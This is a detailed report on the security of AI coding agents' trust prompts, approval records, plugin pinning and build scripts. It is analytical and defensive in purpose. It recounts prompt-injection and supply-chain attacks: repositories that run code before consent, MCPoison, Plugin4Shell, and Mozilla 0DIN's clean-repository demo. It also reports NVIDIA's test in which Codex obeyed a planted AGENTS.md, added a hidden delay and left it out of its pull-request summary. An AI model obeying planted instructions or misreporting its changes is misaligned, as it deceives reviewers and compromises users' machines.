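| Grok Build: Git settings | First keystroke | No approval prompt | Unpatched in 1.0.13 |
| Cursor: worktree setup | Starting the agent in a new worktree | Before | Moved behind the prompt on 23 July 2026; still outside the sandbox |
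| Codex: MCP servers in a trusted project (Datadog) | Opening the project | After | Worked in August 2026 tests; Datadog reports no fix |
| Claude Code: environment settings (Datadog) | Background Git commands | After | Worked in August 2026 tests; consistent with Anthropic's stated design |

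## What the trust prompt asks and what a yes permits

When a trust prompt works properly, nothing in an unfamiliar repository runs until the user has answered. Several of the flaws described above let repository content run before then. Even when the prompt works, the user has to know what a yes allows, and agents differ in how much they disclose.

### Workspace Trust in Visual Studio Code

These prompts resemble Workspace Trust, which Microsoft added to Visual Studio Code in 2021. Before that, the editor and its extensions asked about each danger separately. The Jupyter extension, which displays notebooks that mix code and text, warned that a notebook could run embedded JavaScript. The ESLint extension, which checks JavaScript for mistakes, had its own prompt because it ran code as soon as a project loaded. *Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021) calls this approach "a losing battle". Each newly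 discovered danger added a slightly different prompt, and no answer applied to the whole project.

Microsoft replaced these prompts with a single question about whether the user trusts the people who wrote the files in the folder. Dias explains that the editor can't tell whether code is malicious or where it came from. The user usually knows whether it came from their employer, a friend or a stranger.

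If the user says no, the folder opens in Restricted Mode, where they can still read and edit files. According to Visual Studio Code's current *Workspace Trust* documentation, this mode disables or limits AI agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, project settings and extensions. The terminal is restricted because some command shells run code from the folder they open in, and project settings are restricted because some of them name programs for the editor to start. The mode can't stop a malicious extension that the user has already installed.

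Answering yes lifts all these restrictions at once. The user can also trust a parent folder, and the editor then trusts every project inside it without asking again. Dias keeps Microsoft's code in one trusted folder and everything else in a second folder, where he decides project by project.

Restricted Mode is less convenient for people who rely on agents. Microsoft advises them to stay in it until they have reviewed a project for malicious content, but the mode disables the agent that might have helped with the review.

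### How coding agents adapted the question

Claude Code has no equivalent of Restricted Mode. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* points out that users who decline its trust prompt can't use the tool in that folder. If they accept, Claude Code applies the project's hooks, rules for which actions need no approval, and requests for access to other folders. Rules that forbid an action or require approval apply even without trust, because they only restrict the agent.

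According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), Codex asks whether the user trusts the contents of the folder, and the default answer is no. If the user declines, Codex runs in a restricted state and skips the project's whole `.codex` folder. AGENTS.md is stored outside that folder and isn't on Vaughan's list of what Codex skips, so the model may still receive the project's instructions. According to *Before the First Prompt*, OpenAI began blocking untrusted hooks in version 0.122.0 and added the full startup review for new projects in 0.131.0.

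Google's Gemini CLI, another command-line agent, gives users more information. According to *Trusted Folders*, it scans the folder before asking and lists the commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and changed settings it finds. It also warns about dangerous settings, such as one that turns off the sandbox. Users who decline can continue in a "safe mode", which ignores the project's settings, connects to no MCP servers and asks before every tool call. But the feature is off by default, so users with the default settings never see this prompt.

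Gemini CLI can also use a connected code editor's trust setting, which overrides the agent's own record. A developer who trusted a folder so that the editor could check code style has then also trusted it for the agent.

Cursor confirms in its changelog that its command-line agent also has a workspace trust prompt, but Mascellino reported that a setup command ran before the prompt. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent has its own prompt. The code editor Zed works more like Visual Studio Code. It opens new projects in a restricted mode and doesn't apply their settings or start the MCP servers those settings define until the user trusts the project.

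### Adversa's comparison of four agents

On 7 May 2026, Adversa AI published a comparison of what four command-line agents tell users before they accept the trust prompt. Utevsky reports in *TrustFall* that all four started a project's MCP servers as soon as the user trusted the folder.

| Agent | Did the prompt mention MCP servers? | Did it list them? | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
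| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes, in general terms | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Because each prompt defaulted to yes, pressing Enter once was enough to start the servers. They ran outside any sandbox with the user's full access, including to stored passwords and other projects, before the model had done anything. A careful user can check Gemini CLI's list, but can't tell from a server's name what its command will do.

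Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust prompt disclosed more, including a warning that a project's MCP file could run code. Users could trust everything, trust the folder with MCP servers disabled, or refuse. In version 2.1.129, which Utevsky tested, the prompt read "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and included a notice that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". Utevsky objects that this understates the permission, because an MCP server can reach any file on the computer that the user can.

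Claude Code's separate approval prompt for MCP servers didn't appear in Adversa's test because the project's settings had marked the servers as approved. Utevsky found that Anthropic's 2025 fix for the self-approval flaw reported by Check Point only stopped servers from starting before the user accepted the trust prompt. After that, the project's approval of its own servers still took effect.

Utevsky also found that Claude Code treated another risky setting more strictly. If a project's settings would bypass permission prompts, letting the agent use its built-in tools without asking, Claude Code showed a second warning in red, and the default answer was to exit. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had fixed a flaw (CVE-2026-33068) that let the same setting skip the trust prompt. The settings that approved MCP servers produced no second warning, even though those servers could run a stranger's program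 without any decision by the model.

### Whether accepting the prompt is consent

Anthropic declined Adversa's report because it treats the trust prompt as the security boundary and a yes as consent to the project's whole configuration. It said the second warning for bypassing permissions was an extra layer of defense on a different part of the product, so its absence elsewhere didn't mean a boundary was missing.

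Adversa accepts that Anthropic can decide where to put the boundary, but objects that users can't consent to something they haven't been shown. Utevsky argues that a reasonable person would take trusting a folder to mean trusting the code inside it, and wouldn't expect a program to start immediately with access to the rest of the computer. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* similarly questions whether uninformed consent counts as legal consent. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* also says the dispute is about disclosure.

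Anthropic's position has some practical support. Dias similarly argued in 2021 that contributing to a project means trusting its authors, because installing its packages, building it and running its tests all execute their code. A developer who plans to do this anyway gains little by refusing an MCP server from the same authors.

But someone deciding whether to use a library may only want the agent to explain how it works. In Claude Code, that person gets the same prompt as a contributor and has to accept it to get any help. They have no reason to expect that accepting it will start a server, and nothing in the prompt Adversa tested indicated this. Adversa didn't measure how many users misunderstand the prompt, but its comparison shows that neither Claude Code's prompt nor Copilot CLI's gave users the information they needed to decide about MCP servers.

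### What has changed since May

Claude Code's trust prompt now discloses more than it did in the version Adversa tested. According to Anthropic, the prompt lists the actions the project would allow without approval and the additional folders the project would open to the agent. This addresses one of the three routes in Adversa's report, in which a project's settings approved particular tool calls in advance.

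The other two routes used settings that let a project approve its own MCP servers. Anthropic doesn't say in its description of the startup prompt whether the prompt lists those servers. It says Claude Code ignores approvals committed to a repository until the user trusts the folder. After that, the approvals appear to take effect, as they did in May, so a hostile project may still avoid the separate MCP prompt.

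The trust prompt gives more detail when a user moves a running session into another folder. Version 2.1.246, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) covered in August, made the new folder's settings and hooks take effect immediately. Anthropic says the prompt lists the hooks and helper commands that would become active, as well as the rules and folders. If the user declines, the session stays in its current folder.

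More features now require trust. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic changed the `/ultrareview` command to check trust before running Git, which should close the cloud review route that Manifold found still open in September. A week later, Anthropic began requiring a separate trust prompt for additional folders before they can register plugin sources.

### Why one answer covers unlike permissions

Combining the questions made sense in Visual Studio Code because they all concerned the same danger, that a malicious task, a debugger setting or a checking tool could run code on the user's machine. A coding agent also reads text, follows instructions and sends data to a model provider, so the same yes now covers permissions with quite different risks.

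| What a yes can permit | Why a user might want it | What a hostile author could do | What agents do separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads project files | To ask about the code | Plant text that misleads the model | Visual Studio Code disables agents in untrusted folders |
| The model follows instruction files | To match the project's conventions | Steer the model's choices | Claude Code lists files imported from outside the working folder |
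| The program applies permission rules | To have fewer interruptions | Let the agent run certain commands without asking | Claude Code lists the rules in its trust prompt |
| The program starts hooks and MCP servers | To get automatic checks and extra tools | Run commands with the user's access | Codex reviews hooks; Claude Code can ask about MCP servers |
| The program sends credentials | To connect to a service | Steal the credentials | Claude Code withholds some from remote servers that a project names |

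A user could reasonably accept some of these and refuse others. Someone studying an unfamiliar library needs the model to read its files but doesn't need its hooks. The old Claude Code prompt partly allowed this by letting users trust the folder without its MCP servers.

Claude Code blocks some of these permissions automatically, which protects users who would have said yes without thinking. If a project's configuration would put the user's Anthropic key or cloud password into a request to a remote MCP server, Claude Code substitutes an empty value. Few legitimate projects need these credentials, and users who want to share one can copy it into a variable with a different name. Claude Code also ignores any project setting that would turn on auto mode.

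It is harder to decide in advance whether a repository should be allowed to start processes, because many teams share useful hooks and servers. Utevsky proposes a separate question for MCP servers, with "no" as the default and individual approval for each new server. The web application described earlier has one server, so it would need one extra question on the first visit. A project with ten servers would need ten, which starts to recreate the problem Microsoft was trying to solve.

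Prompts that ask separate questions also need to offer suitable answers. In the forum thread *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls*, a Cursor user asks to choose how widely an approval applies. According to the reply, Cursor's editor lets users run a command once, allow it everywhere or skip it, but not allow it for just one project. A developer who is tired of approving one project's test command can therefore stop the prompts only by allowing the command in every project, including ones from strangers.

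Claude Code follows a better rule for prompts that appear during a session, offering "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the answer would allow. A user who approves `npm test` this way can see exactly which commands the saved rule covers. On 30 October, Anthropic applied the same principle to the list of recently blocked actions, where users can no longer approve an action they can't read in full. If the trust prompt followed this rule, it would have to show every command that a yes would start.

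### How people answer repeated prompts

More detail helps only if people read it. The Visual Studio Code team ran into this problem when it designed Workspace Trust. The first version opened folders in Restricted Mode and told users so with icons and a quiet notification. The team planned to ask about trust only when a feature needed it. Dias reports that people ignored the notification and that usage data showed "a very low rate" of granting trust through it. In user studies, people thought they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it. The team therefore switched to a large dialog that appeared as soon as the user opened a folder.

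Dias doesn't give the rate or the number of people studied. The result is also about people overlooking a notice, whereas critics of the agents' prompts worry about people who see the question and accept it without reading. Utevsky says developers click through such prompts dozens of times a week, and SecurityWeek compares them to a Chrome warning that almost everyone dismisses, but neither provides data. The concern is plausible, but judging how serious it is would require data on how often users decline and whether a list of servers changes their answer.

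Visual Studio Code has since gone back to something like its original design. By default, it no longer asks about trust on startup and opens new folders in Restricted Mode. A banner across the top of the window is harder to miss than the icons used in 2021, but some users will probably still wonder why features don't work.

Anthropic has tried to reduce the number of permission questions users face. It lists shared rules for safe commands as a way to limit prompt fatigue, and the classifier in auto mode removes most of the remaining questions. Both approaches make the trust prompt more important, because users accept a project's shared rules there and because it also covers hooks and servers that start without any action by the model for the classifier to review.

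A prompt can also misdescribe the action it asks about, so even a careful reader may approve the wrong thing. An answer that was correct when given may become wrong later. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* found that Gemini CLI loads later changes to a trusted project's settings without asking again.

The default determines what happens to users who answer without reading. In Visual Studio Code, a user who ignores the banner stays in Restricted Mode. Just pressing Enter declines in Codex, but it started the project's servers in the four agents Adversa tested.

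## Approvals tied to a name, a folder or exact contents

Agents save users' approvals to avoid asking the same question repeatedly. What an agent saves determines whether an approval still protects anyone after the project changes. If it saves only the name of an approved server, a colleague can change the command that name refers to without anyone noticing. Saving the exact command prevents this, but the agent then has to ask again whenever the command is edited. Developers faced the same choice long before coding agents, most familiarly in SSH, the standard way to log in to another computer over a network.

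### Trust on first use

Every SSH server has a pair of keys, one public and one secret. The first time a developer connects, the SSH program has no record of the server's public key, so it displays a fingerprint, a short code computed from the key, and asks whether to continue. If the developer agrees, the program saves the server's name and public key in a file on the developer's machine. On later visits, it compares the server's public key with the saved one and connects without asking if they match. If they differ, it prints a large warning and, by default, refuses to connect until someone removes the old entry.

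Trust on first use means accepting something when it first appears and remembering that decision. The first connection to a server has no protection because the program has no saved key to compare with the one it receives. An attacker who intercepts that connection can offer a different key, and the program will save it as genuine. A developer can check the key's fingerprint against a copy published elsewhere, such as on the server owner's website, but the program accepts a "yes" whether or not anyone checked.

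Legitimate changes trigger the warning too. In March 2023, GitHub replaced one of its host keys after accidentally exposing the private key in a public repository. Developers whose machines had stored the old key got the same warning an attack would cause.

SSH can have a strict rule because servers rarely change their keys, whereas project configuration changes often, usually for good reasons. An SSH key also identifies only the server, so SSH gives no warning when the files on that server change. In a repository, the commands can change while the folder and the colleagues stay the same.

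### An approval as a record of four things

Any approval can be treated as a record of four things: what it identifies, which contents it covers, what powers it grants and how long it lasts. An SSH record identifies a server by its name and key, covers none of the server's files, permits a connection, and lasts until the key changes or the user deletes it.

Agents' approval records often grant much more, such as permission to start a program with the user's full access. These approvals can also outlast the session in which the user gave them. According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Codex 0.166.0 fixed a fault so that a user's existing approvals carry over when they resume or branch a session.

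Leaving a detail out of an approval record makes the approval broader. If the record omits the contents, the approval still applies after they change, which is how Cursor's approval of MCP servers failed in 2025.

### Approval by name: MCPoison

Cursor asked users to approve each MCP server the first time it appeared in a project. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied the approval to the server's name alone, a flaw they called MCPoison. Anyone who could commit to the project could later replace the command under that name, and Cursor would run the new one without asking again.

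Researchers at Check Point got approval in Cursor for a harmless command, then replaced it with one that gave them remote access to the test machine. Cursor tied the approval to a name and didn't check whether the command had changed. The new command ran every time the user opened the project, so a single approval gave the attacker lasting access.

The attacker needs write access to a repository that the victim already uses. Most strangers don't have this, but someone using a colleague's stolen account might, as might a contributor who behaves well until the victim has approved the definition. Reading the definition carefully before approving it would not have helped, because it was still harmless then.

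Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, now triggers the approval prompt. This is safe, but everyone who uses the file also gets the prompt when a colleague only tidies its layout.

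### Approval by folder: CVE-2026-40068

Trusting a folder covers even more than approving a server by name, because one answer applies to all the configuration in a project, including settings added later. Mindgard found that Gemini CLI loads later changes without asking again, which follows from this design. The protection then depends entirely on identifying the folder correctly, and in Claude Code that identification failed as well.

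Several worktrees can share one Git repository, and a small file records where the shared data is. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) explains that Claude Code used this file to check whether the user already trusted a folder, but didn't validate its contents. A hostile repository could therefore pass as a project the user had trusted earlier, and Claude Code would skip the trust prompt and run the repository's hooks immediately.

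Following the link between worktrees was reasonable, since a user who trusts a project presumably trusts a second working folder for it. The mistake was to rely on the repository's own data to determine which project it belonged to. The attacker had to know or guess the path of a folder the victim had trusted, which made the attack harder, but people don't treat folder names as secrets.

The flaw affected versions from 2.1.63 until version 2.1.84 fixed it. GitLab rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. Users who had never relied on stored trust for any other project would have been safe. Each additional trusted folder gave an attacker another path to guess.

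Git's maintainers added a folder-based scheme, the `safe.directory` setting, in 2022 to protect people who share a computer. Git now refuses to work in a repository that belongs to another user account unless the person running it has listed the folder as safe. Git ignores any such entry in the repository's own settings, so a repository can't add itself to the list, a protection that Claude Code's check lacked.

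But `safe.directory` checks which account owns the files on the machine, not who wrote them. When a developer unpacks a stranger's archive, the files normally belong to the developer's own account, so the check passes. The setting therefore gives little protection against the Git configuration attacks described earlier, in which the victim receives a complete folder.

### Approval by contents: Codex hooks

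Content-bound approval lasts only while the approved text stays the same. Programs usually check this by storing a hash, a short value computed from the text, then recomputing it later and comparing the two. Changing a single character changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly write a second text with the same hash.

In version 0.129.0, OpenAI's Codex began hashing each command hook's definition and skipping the hook until the user had reviewed it. Earlier versions already blocked hooks in untrusted projects, but trusting a project meant accepting all its current and future hooks. According to *Before the First Prompt*, version 0.147.0 then blocked symlink traversal, in which a link inside one folder leads to files outside it.

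Vaughan (2026) points out in *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* that changing one character of a hook's command makes the hook untrusted again. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, the same rule applies to hooks that come with a plugin, so installing the plugin doesn't approve them. Codex keeps its approvals in the user's configuration, outside the repository. Documentation on pkg.go.dev for a tool that reads these records shows that each entry identifies a hook by its file, event and position.

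That tool looks for hooks with no entry, such as one added after the user approved the others. It doesn't recompute the hash, so it can't detect a changed command and relies on Codex for that. An administrator who audited a team's machines with this tool alone would be checking approvals only by name.

The larger limit is that Codex's hash covers a hook's definition but not the scripts, programs or other files the definition refers to, as Datadog's *Before the First Prompt* notes. This affects ordinary hooks. In the main example in OpenAI's documentation, five of the six hooks are short commands that run a Python script stored in the repository. A colleague could rewrite any of those scripts without changing the definition, and Codex would not ask for approval again.

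A skipped hook can also cause trouble. Aident's *Codex Desktop Project Hooks Not Running?* describes a start hook that the desktop application silently ignored, although the user had trusted the project. The hook ran only after the user approved its exact definition in the command-line version and restarted the desktop application. Teams also use hooks to block dangerous commands. If a colleague improves such a hook, the block stops working on everyone else's machine until each person approves the new version. Codex's command-line version makes this easier to notice by printing a warning at startup when hooks need review.

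The tool direnv has used content-bound approval for years. When someone enters a project's folder in a terminal, direnv sets up the project's environment by running a script called `.envrc`, which could contain any command. It does not run the script until the user allows it, and it ties that permission to the file's location and contents, so editing the file or moving the project cancels the permission.

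direnv has the same gap as Codex. An `.envrc` can load another file, and direnv's documentation warns that its approval check doesn't cover files loaded this way. For scripts from the web, direnv offers a command that takes the expected hash along with the address, so the approved text also fixes the contents of what it downloads. Users can also tell direnv to allow everything under a chosen folder regardless of contents, which turns it back into approval by folder.

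| Scheme | What the record identifies | Contents it covers | What it permits | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH host key | Server name and key | None of the server's files | Connecting to the server | A changed key |
| Cursor MCP approval before 1.3 | Server name within a project | Anything under that name | Starting the server's command | Removal or a new name |
| Cursor MCP approval since 1.3 | Server entry | The exact entry | Starting the server's command | Any edit to the entry |
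| Claude Code folder trust | Folder | All project settings, including later ones | Hooks, permission rules and other settings | Removal by the user |
| Git's `safe.directory` | Folder path | Anything in the repository | Running Git there despite another owner | Removal by the user |
| Codex hook review | Hook's file, event and position | The definition, but not the scripts it calls | Running the command | Any edit to the definition |
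| direnv | Path of `.envrc` | The file, but not others it loads | Running the script on entering the folder | Any edit or a move |

None of these schemes limits what an approved command can reach once it starts. Even the strictest record only controls which text runs.

### Pinning to a reviewed commit

Plugins need a broader check than a hook's hash, because one plugin can contain skills, hooks, servers and scripts. Red Hat (2026) says Claude Code plugin updates have no version pinning or content hash. Reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment, so a single malicious commit reaches everyone who installs after it. Red Hat also notes that a skill may invoke a command that calls a script that contacts a server, so hashing any one piece has limited value.

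Plugin catalogs, known as marketplaces, can prevent this by pinning a plugin to one commit. The pin uses the commit's identifier, a 40-character hash that Git computes from all the files in the commit and its history. It therefore covers the scripts that a hash of a hook definition leaves out, but not anything those scripts download when they run. A reviewer can read the plugin at that commit, pin it and expect every user to receive the same files.

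Red Hat's description must apply to installations without a pin, because Claude Code accepts pins in marketplace entries. But for part of 2026, even a pin did not guarantee that the agent installed the pinned files. On 17 September, the security company AIR published a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* found that all four asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Git looks up names as well as identifiers, and whoever controls a repository chooses its names. A plugin's owner could abuse this to make Git supply different files while the agent reported a clean installation at the pinned commit.

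AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an agent can install the replacement automatically. The victim must already have a plugin from the affected repository, but can be attacked even after choosing a trusted marketplace and a reviewed version. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways an attacker could control the repository: the author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the project changes hands. AIR reports that it had earlier found 925 skills whose repositories could be taken over, affecting 134,000 agents.

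A marketplace can't fully fix the problem because the agent resolves the pin on the user's machine. According to AIR, a marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting only code hosts that forbid the misleading names. In practice, that would mean accepting only GitHub, and it still wouldn't protect Gemini CLI, which made the mistake in a different way. AIR has a commercial interest here, since it sells its own marketplace and says its customers were not affected. This doesn't change the technical point, because only the agent can compare the files it receives with the pin.

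The fix is small. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the agent has to identify the commit it actually checked out and stop if that commit doesn't match the pin.

| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179, released 16 June 2026 |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix found by 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

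Digital Matters found no mention of Plugin4Shell in Claude Code's release notes, whereas Codex's changelog includes a line about verifying plugin checkouts. It also found no CVE, so administrators who decide on updates by searching for CVEs would have missed the flaw. GitHub's documentation said that changes to a repository's branches did not affect pinned installations in Copilot, but Plugin4Shell broke that assurance.

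### What a signature proves

Git also lets developers sign commits with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the secret key signed that exact commit. The author's name on an unsigned commit is weaker evidence, because Git lets people enter any name they like.

In the four-part model, a rule to accept anything signed by a certain person identifies a key and covers whatever its holder signs, so it resembles an SSH host key more than a pin. With this rule, the agent could reject unsigned changes from someone who steals a maintainer's GitHub password but not the signing key, or who takes over an abandoned repository. It would still accept changes from a maintainer who turns malicious, because the signature would be valid.

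In early 2024, a contributor added a backdoor to xz, a compression tool used throughout Linux, and signed the releases that contained it. The contributor had spent years earning the project's trust. The signatures correctly showed who had published the files, but not whether that person meant well.

A signature doesn't show that anybody read the code. Many developers set Git to sign every commit automatically, so if a coding agent commits from their machine, its work may carry the developer's signature before the developer has looked at it. A reviewer's signed statement that they examined a particular version is stronger evidence, but its value depends on how thorough the review was. Pins and signatures work best together, because the signature identifies who approved a version and the pin fixes which files they approved.

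### What exact approval costs a team

Tying approval to exact contents increases the number of approval prompts. Suppose a team of 20 people has a project with five executable entries, such as hooks and local servers, and each entry changes once a month. If every member must approve every change, the team answers 20 × 5 = 100 prompts a month. With approval by name, it answers none after the initial setup.

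| Scheme | Questions at setup | Questions in each later month |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by folder | 20 | 0 |
| Approval by name | 100 | 0 |
| Exact contents, every member asked | 100 | 100 |
| Exact contents, one shared reviewer | 5 | 5 |
| Exact contents, two shared reviewers | 10 | 10 |

Each member gets only five questions a month, but that is 60 a year, and prompt fatigue grows when nearly all of them are about harmless changes by colleagues. If changes to scripts also raised questions, and each entry called one script that changed four times a month, the monthly total across all members would rise from 100 to 500.

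With shared review, one person checks each change and the rest of the team's agents accept the approved hash. If 20 people each spend a minute on the approval question for each of five monthly changes, they use 100 minutes a month. In the same time, one reviewer could spend 20 minutes on each change, which is long enough to read the scripts as well.

Shared review also changes an attack's chance of success. Suppose that anyone who sees a hostile change has a 10% chance of missing it, independently of everyone else. If all 20 members decide for themselves, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With one shared reviewer it is 10%, and with two who must both approve it is 1%.

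However, a single reviewer's mistake reaches all 20 machines, so the average number of compromised people is two whether each developer decides individually (20 × 0.1) or one reviewer decides for everyone (0.1 × 20). Two reviewers reduce it to 0.2. The 10% is only an illustration, and real colleagues would warn each other once somebody noticed the change. But if one developer's passwords open the team's shared systems, the chance that at least one person accepts the change matters more than the average, which favors shared review.

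The approved hashes need to be stored where the author of a change can't edit them. If they are in the same repository and the same people can commit to them, an attacker can change a command and its approval together. That would recreate the flaw that let projects approve their own MCP servers before the user had consented.

Codex already has part of such a system for companies. An administrator can define managed hooks, which Codex trusts by policy and which users can't disable in its hook browser. The administrator can also make Codex ignore all hooks from users, projects and plugins. The company has to install and update the scripts that managed hooks call, and OpenAI advises keeping them in a managed folder. If that folder's permissions are sound, someone who can commit to the project can't change the scripts. But a developer who wants to fix a broken formatter also has to wait for the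 administrator.

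## Build scripts and dependencies that the agent runs for its task

A repository with no hooks, MCP servers or plugins can still run code on the user's machine if the user asks the agent to install or test the project. Installing the project downloads other people's packages, some of which contain scripts. Testing it runs both the project's code and the packages' code. Harmful code can run this way even if the agent follows no hostile instruction, because running the code is the task. An approval that covers only hooks or servers doesn't restrict the code run during installation or testing.

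### When a package's code runs

A project lists the packages it needs in its manifest, such as package.json, and those packages can require others. Some packages need to run steps during installation, such as compiling a component for the user's type of computer. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, therefore lets packages include install scripts, which for years ran automatically with the user's full access. The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026) quotes GitHub, npm's owner, calling install scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem".

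Other languages run a package's code at different times. *Install script allowlists* (2026) surveyed dozens of package managers in June, a month before npm changed its default. The table lists some of them, with npm's entry updated to show the new default.

| Package manager | When a dependency's code can run | Does the user approve each package? |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 (JavaScript) | On installation | Yes |
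| pnpm 10 and later (JavaScript) | On installation | Yes |
| Bun (JavaScript) | On installation | Yes, except for a built-in list of well-known packages |
| Composer (PHP) | When a plugin loads | Yes |
| pip (Python) | When pip builds a package from source | No, but users can refuse all source packages |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | When it builds a native component | No |
| Cargo (Rust) | During compilation | No |
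| Gradle (Java) | When Gradle reads the build files, before compilation | No |
| Go's own tools | When someone runs a program or test that uses it | No, because downloading and compiling run none of it |

A few package managers rely on a sandbox instead of approvals. OCaml's package manager, opam, runs every package's build and install commands without network access and limits where they can write.

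### What changes when an agent runs the build

Build code has the same access whether a person or an agent runs it, and people often install packages without reading them. An agent mainly removes the pauses in which someone might notice a problem. It can install packages, hit an error, apply the suggested fix and try again before the user looks at the screen.

Permission prompts restore some of those pauses, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the prompts. Anthropic also says people stop paying close attention, though the acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that in auto mode, Claude Code also encourages the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

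Auto mode's classifier has a default exception for installing packages that the repository's manifest already declares. Simon Willison has published the text of the rule, which lists package.json and several similar files and requires standard commands. The exception makes sense in a team's own project, where colleagues chose the packages, but in a stranger's project, the stranger decides what it covers by writing the manifest. The classifier also treats the working directory as trusted by default, even if the user has just cloned it.

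The classifier blocks commands that download and run code. But Anthropic designed it to receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without file contents or command output, so that hostile text in them can't influence its decision. It can therefore recognize a download-and-run command that the agent types. If a script already in the repository does the same thing, the classifier receives the command that starts the script but not the script's text.

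Vague requests add to the difficulty. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had dangerously exceeded its user's wishes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. These cases weren't specifically about installing software, but a request like "Get this project running" could easily cause the same mistake. Zhu and colleagues found that poisoned code ran most often when users asked for tests, which also suggests that ordinary requests can carry much of the risk.

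### Mozilla 0DIN's clean repository

On 25 June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN, a bug bounty program for AI systems, published a demonstration in which fixing a setup error was enough to compromise a machine. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get a freshly cloned Python project running. Claude Code followed the setup notes and installed the requirements, then hit an error because the project had not been initialized. The error message included the initialization command, so Claude Code ran it.

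The command started a setup script from the repository. The script fetched a value from a network record that the attacker controlled, then executed that value. This gave the attacker a live command line on the developer's machine, with the developer's access to files and passwords. The terminal showed only two routine setup messages.

Hall and Engelbrecht emphasize that the harmful command was never in the repository, so a reviewer or scanner couldn't have found it there. The attacker could also replace the command at any time without making a commit, so pinning to a reviewed commit would not have protected against it.

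The claim that every file would pass review goes too far. The script openly fetched text from the internet and ran it as a command. A careful reader, or an agent that read the script before running it, could have objected to that without knowing what the text would be. The demonstration is better evidence that agents don't examine a documented fix closely than that the problem was undetectable.

It is also unclear how much stricter permissions would have helped. Hall and Engelbrecht say that nobody had to approve a suspicious command, and they describe the setup step as already authorized. They don't name the permission mode or the model, or say how often the attack worked. In manual mode, Claude Code would normally have asked before running the initialization command, but the prompt would have shown the project's ordinary setup command, which the user would have had little reason to refuse.

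Neither 0DIN's account nor SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* includes a response from Anthropic. eWEEK's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) instead cites Anthropic's existing advice to isolate an agent's files and network access.

Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show users what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script it calls and anything that script fetches. The fetched content is harder to show than the script itself, because a server can return something different by the time the script runs. An agent could at least tell the user that the script runs content from outside the repository, which is reason enough to stop and ask.

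### A dependency that wrote AGENTS.md

Code that runs during a build can also change what the agent does afterwards. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team wrote a small Go program and a malicious library that the program used. It then asked Codex to change the program's greeting in an isolated environment without internet access.

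When the library ran, it checked whether it was inside a Codex environment. If it was, it wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and not to mention it. Codex complied, and also used a code comment to ask AI summarizers not to mention the delay. The summary of the resulting pull request did not mention the delay.

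NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what risk it added beyond that of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether someone comparing the old and new code would see the change. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the attacker must already have code running in the build.

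OpenAI's argument is strongest on a developer's own computer, where a malicious library could steal passwords directly and would gain little by steering the agent. In NVIDIA's test, the library ran in an isolated environment with no internet connection, so it could not have sent anything out itself. The agent's pull request did leave the environment, and it would have carried the attacker's change into the project if a maintainer had merged it. The library could have edited the source code directly, but the instruction file also got the agent to describe the change misleadingly.

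An instruction file created during a build would also influence later Codex sessions if it stayed in the folder, even after the user had removed the library. The file in NVIDIA's test was untracked, meaning Git had no earlier version of it. Git normally lists such files when a developer checks for changes, but someone who reads only the pull request summary would miss it.

NVIDIA recommends pinning exact dependency versions, watching for unexpected file changes and limiting which configuration files an agent can write. The write limits need to cover every process in the build, because a rule that applied only to the agent's editing tool would not have stopped the library from writing the file.

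### Install scripts off by default

Package managers have started to block dependencies' install scripts by default. pnpm, an alternative to npm, made this change in January 2025. npm followed with version 12 on 8 July 2026, according to the registry dates collected by blog.stephane-robert.info.

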